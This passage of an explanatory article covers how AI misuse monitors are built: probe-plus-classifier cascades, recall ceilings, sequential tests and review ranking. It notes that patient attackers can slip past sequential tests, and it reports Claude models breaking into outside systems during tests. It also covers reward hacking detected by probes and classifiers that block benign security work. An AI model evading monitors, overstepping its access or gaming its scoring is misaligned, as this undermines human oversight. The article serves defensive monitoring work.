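from the two raw scores, and refuses if the result passes a second cutoff. Suppose that cutoff is 2. A request with a probe score of 4 and a classifier score of −2 gets 1.3 and goes through. One with scores of 2.5 and 3 gets 2.7, and the system refuses it.

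This differs from the Gemini cascade in two ways. The probe's score still counts after escalation, instead of being replaced by Flash's verdict. There is also no upper cutoff above which the second check is skipped, so a probe score can't trigger a refusal by itself. Very high scores are rare, so checking them takes little extra compute.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system refused 0.05%. A company could hardly refuse 5.5% of requests, but it can have a small model read them.

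The first cutoff has to be lenient because the second classifier never sees what the probe clears. The share of harmful requests that the probe escalates is therefore a ceiling on what the whole system can catch. For bell-curve probes, the ceiling is:

| Benign requests escalated | Ceiling, d′ = 2 | Ceiling, d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 37% | 75% |
| 5.5% | 66% | 92% |
| 10% | 76% | 96% |

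In an earlier version with two text classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues used harmful examples to set the first cutoff, choosing one that flagged the vast majority of their red-teaming data. Only for the second cutoff did they limit how many benign conversations could be flagged. This suits a system that uses its first stage to catch attacks and its second to avoid disrupting honest users.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real case of the ceiling. The company was looking for tests in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into outside systems. Its first search selected about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the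 9.2 million (about 1.9%) that matched. The review found all four incidents and no others as severe.

Most of the benefit of the probe is in computing cost, which the next table gives relative to Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers.

| System | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier on every exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
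| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the third system, the small classifier used about 77% of the compute because it had to read everything. Replacing it with a probe that needs almost no compute removed most of that. The refusal rate was slightly higher than in the previous two systems. It looks better in the paper's comparison with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first published version.

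### Adding evidence over time

A monitor can also leave the middle cases undecided and wait. Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios as readings arrive. It raises an alarm when the total reaches an upper boundary and clears the case when the total reaches a lower one. For a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate m, the boundaries are approximately

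upper = ln((1 − m)/α)

lower = ln(m/(1 − α))

With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, these are 4.50 and −2.29. Suppose each reading has a d′ of only 1. A reading of x then adds x − 0.5 to the total. Five turns of a conversation might go as follows:

| Turn | Reading | Added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
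| 5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.6 |

The test raises an alarm at the fifth turn, although no single reading reaches 2.33, the cutoff for a 1% false-alarm rate on one reading. By Wald's approximations, it needs about eight readings on average to decide a harmful case and between four and five to decide a benign one. A test with a fixed number of readings would need about 13 for the same error rates.

The theory assumes that readings are independent and that a case is harmful from the start or not at all. Conversations fit neither assumption well. A patient attacker could ask innocent questions for a few turns until the test clears them. If the operator removes the lower boundary so that the test never clears anyone, ten harmless turns would still bring the total to about −5, and evidence from later harmful turns would first have to cancel that out. A common remedy is to reset the total to zero whenever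 it would go negative, so that harmless turns can't build up a negative total. But the monitor will then raise a false alarm in any harmless conversation that runs long enough, so the operator has to set the upper boundary according to how long conversations are in practice.

The likelihood ratios also have to be right. The e-valuator that Schirmer and colleagues tested accumulates evidence in much the same way, using estimated ratios, and its correct alarms came later than those from a plain cutoff on each step. Sequential tests look most promising for agents that run for hours, which give a monitor many readings and leave it time to act. Researchers are already building probes for such work. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect, in real time, when a model cheats on the measure used to score it.

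### Ranking cases for people to read

When people review conversations afterwards, the limit is usually how many they can read, so the operator can skip the fixed cutoff and give reviewers the highest-scoring conversations each day.

Suppose 100 of a million daily cases are harmful, reviewers can read 200 cases a day, and the probe has a d′ of 2. The 200 highest-scoring cases have scores above about 3.55 and include about six harmful ones. If a model update then raises every score by half a standard deviation, a fixed cutoff of 3.55 would flag nearly 1,200 cases, far more than reviewers can read, while taking the top 200 would still select the same cases as before. The drawback of always taking the top 200 is that reviewers read no more cases during an attack than on a quiet day.

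A ranking can also reflect how serious a case is. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic now has Claude assess its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude outputs whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm and how urgently a person should look at it. Like a probe, this takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

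At a 1% false-alarm rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It therefore misses mostly less urgent cases, which is better than the reverse. Because these rates are measured against another model's judgments, they don't account for harmful conversations that both missed. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't.

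### Milder actions and wider margins

Developers can also soften a cutoff by changing what happens when a score exceeds it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions a safeguard that hands the request to an Opus model instead of refusing it. A user who triggers the safeguard by mistake still gets an answer, which is usually much better than a refusal. Because false alarms do less harm under this design, a lower cutoff is justified.

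Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers work this way, and Claude Opus 4.8 handles the requests they block. The classifiers sort requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as installing security updates. In a description of these safeguards, Anthropic says it aims to block the two most dangerous groups, but sets the boundary so that a request must look very clearly safe to pass. It calls the extra blocked region a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. As a result, the classifiers block a large fraction of low-risk security work and some entirely benign work. For biology, Anthropic began with a very broad classifier and refined it later, arguing that the alternative was to delay the model's release.

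"Classifier" can mean a probe, a text-reading model or both, so these statements aren't evidence about probes specifically. They do show that graded written categories can still be enforced with a single boundary. A band would instead send requests near the boundary to a closer check, which only helps if that check can tell a defender from an attacker. In penetration testing, the same request may come from either. Anthropic says that what matters there is who is asking and with what authorisation, and a second reading of the text may not reveal that.

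### The case for one cutoff

A single cutoff is faster than a cutoff followed by a second check. A probe's score is ready as soon as the model has processed a token, but during a second check the system must either hold back its answer or risk showing something harmful. A one-second delay hardly matters in an overnight review, but users can notice it if it happens in one conversation out of twenty.

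A single cutoff is also easy to audit. If a refused user complains, the operator can look up one score and the cutoff it exceeded. With a cascade, the operator needs both scores, the weights, both cutoffs and the version of each model. Similarly, Kramár and colleagues prefer fixed cutoffs to randomised ones because randomised cutoffs are harder to debug and reason about.

A cascade can keep the guarantee on false alarms, although the guarantee is simplest with one cutoff. The operator can fix the first cutoff and the weights in advance, run benign cases through the whole system, and give every case that the first stage clears the lowest possible final score. Setting the final cutoff from these scores takes the same number of cases as before, 299 for a 1% limit or about 6,000 for a 0.05% limit. The guarantee lapses if either stage changes, and the method needs a graded final score. When the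 second stage answers only yes or no, as Flash does in the Gemini cascade, its false alarms inside the band set a minimum false-alarm rate that the operator can reduce only by changing the band or the model's instructions.

The most serious objection to a cascade is that it has more settings to get wrong. With ten candidate values per setting, one cutoff gives ten monitors to compare, while two cutoffs, a weight and a smoothing factor give 10,000. An operator with 20 harmful examples will find many combinations that catch all of them by luck. Altman and Royston warn about the same problem in medicine. They say researchers should never try several cutpoints and keep the most impressive one, because this exaggerates the difference between their groups, perhaps considerably.

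When data are scarce, a cruder measurement can even be better. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of a coronary care unit, argues that when few patients have the outcome, a model that uses exact values may be unstable, and cutoffs chosen beforehand on clinical grounds are easier to reproduce and to use at the bedside. Safety monitors for rare harms have the same shortage of cases. But a probe's weights are fixed before the operator chooses a cutoff, so keeping its score doesn't require estimating anything more. Scarce data is therefore a reason not to tune an elaborate cascade on a handful of attacks, but a much weaker reason not to add two monitors' scores with equal weights when the monitors are about equally good.

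An operator who is short of harmful examples can therefore start with one cutoff and, where privacy rules allow, store every score with its conversation. Later, the operator can run a second monitor on stored cases from just below and just above the cutoff, and have people read the ones where the two monitors disagree. If the second monitor is usually right in those cases, a band is worth adding.
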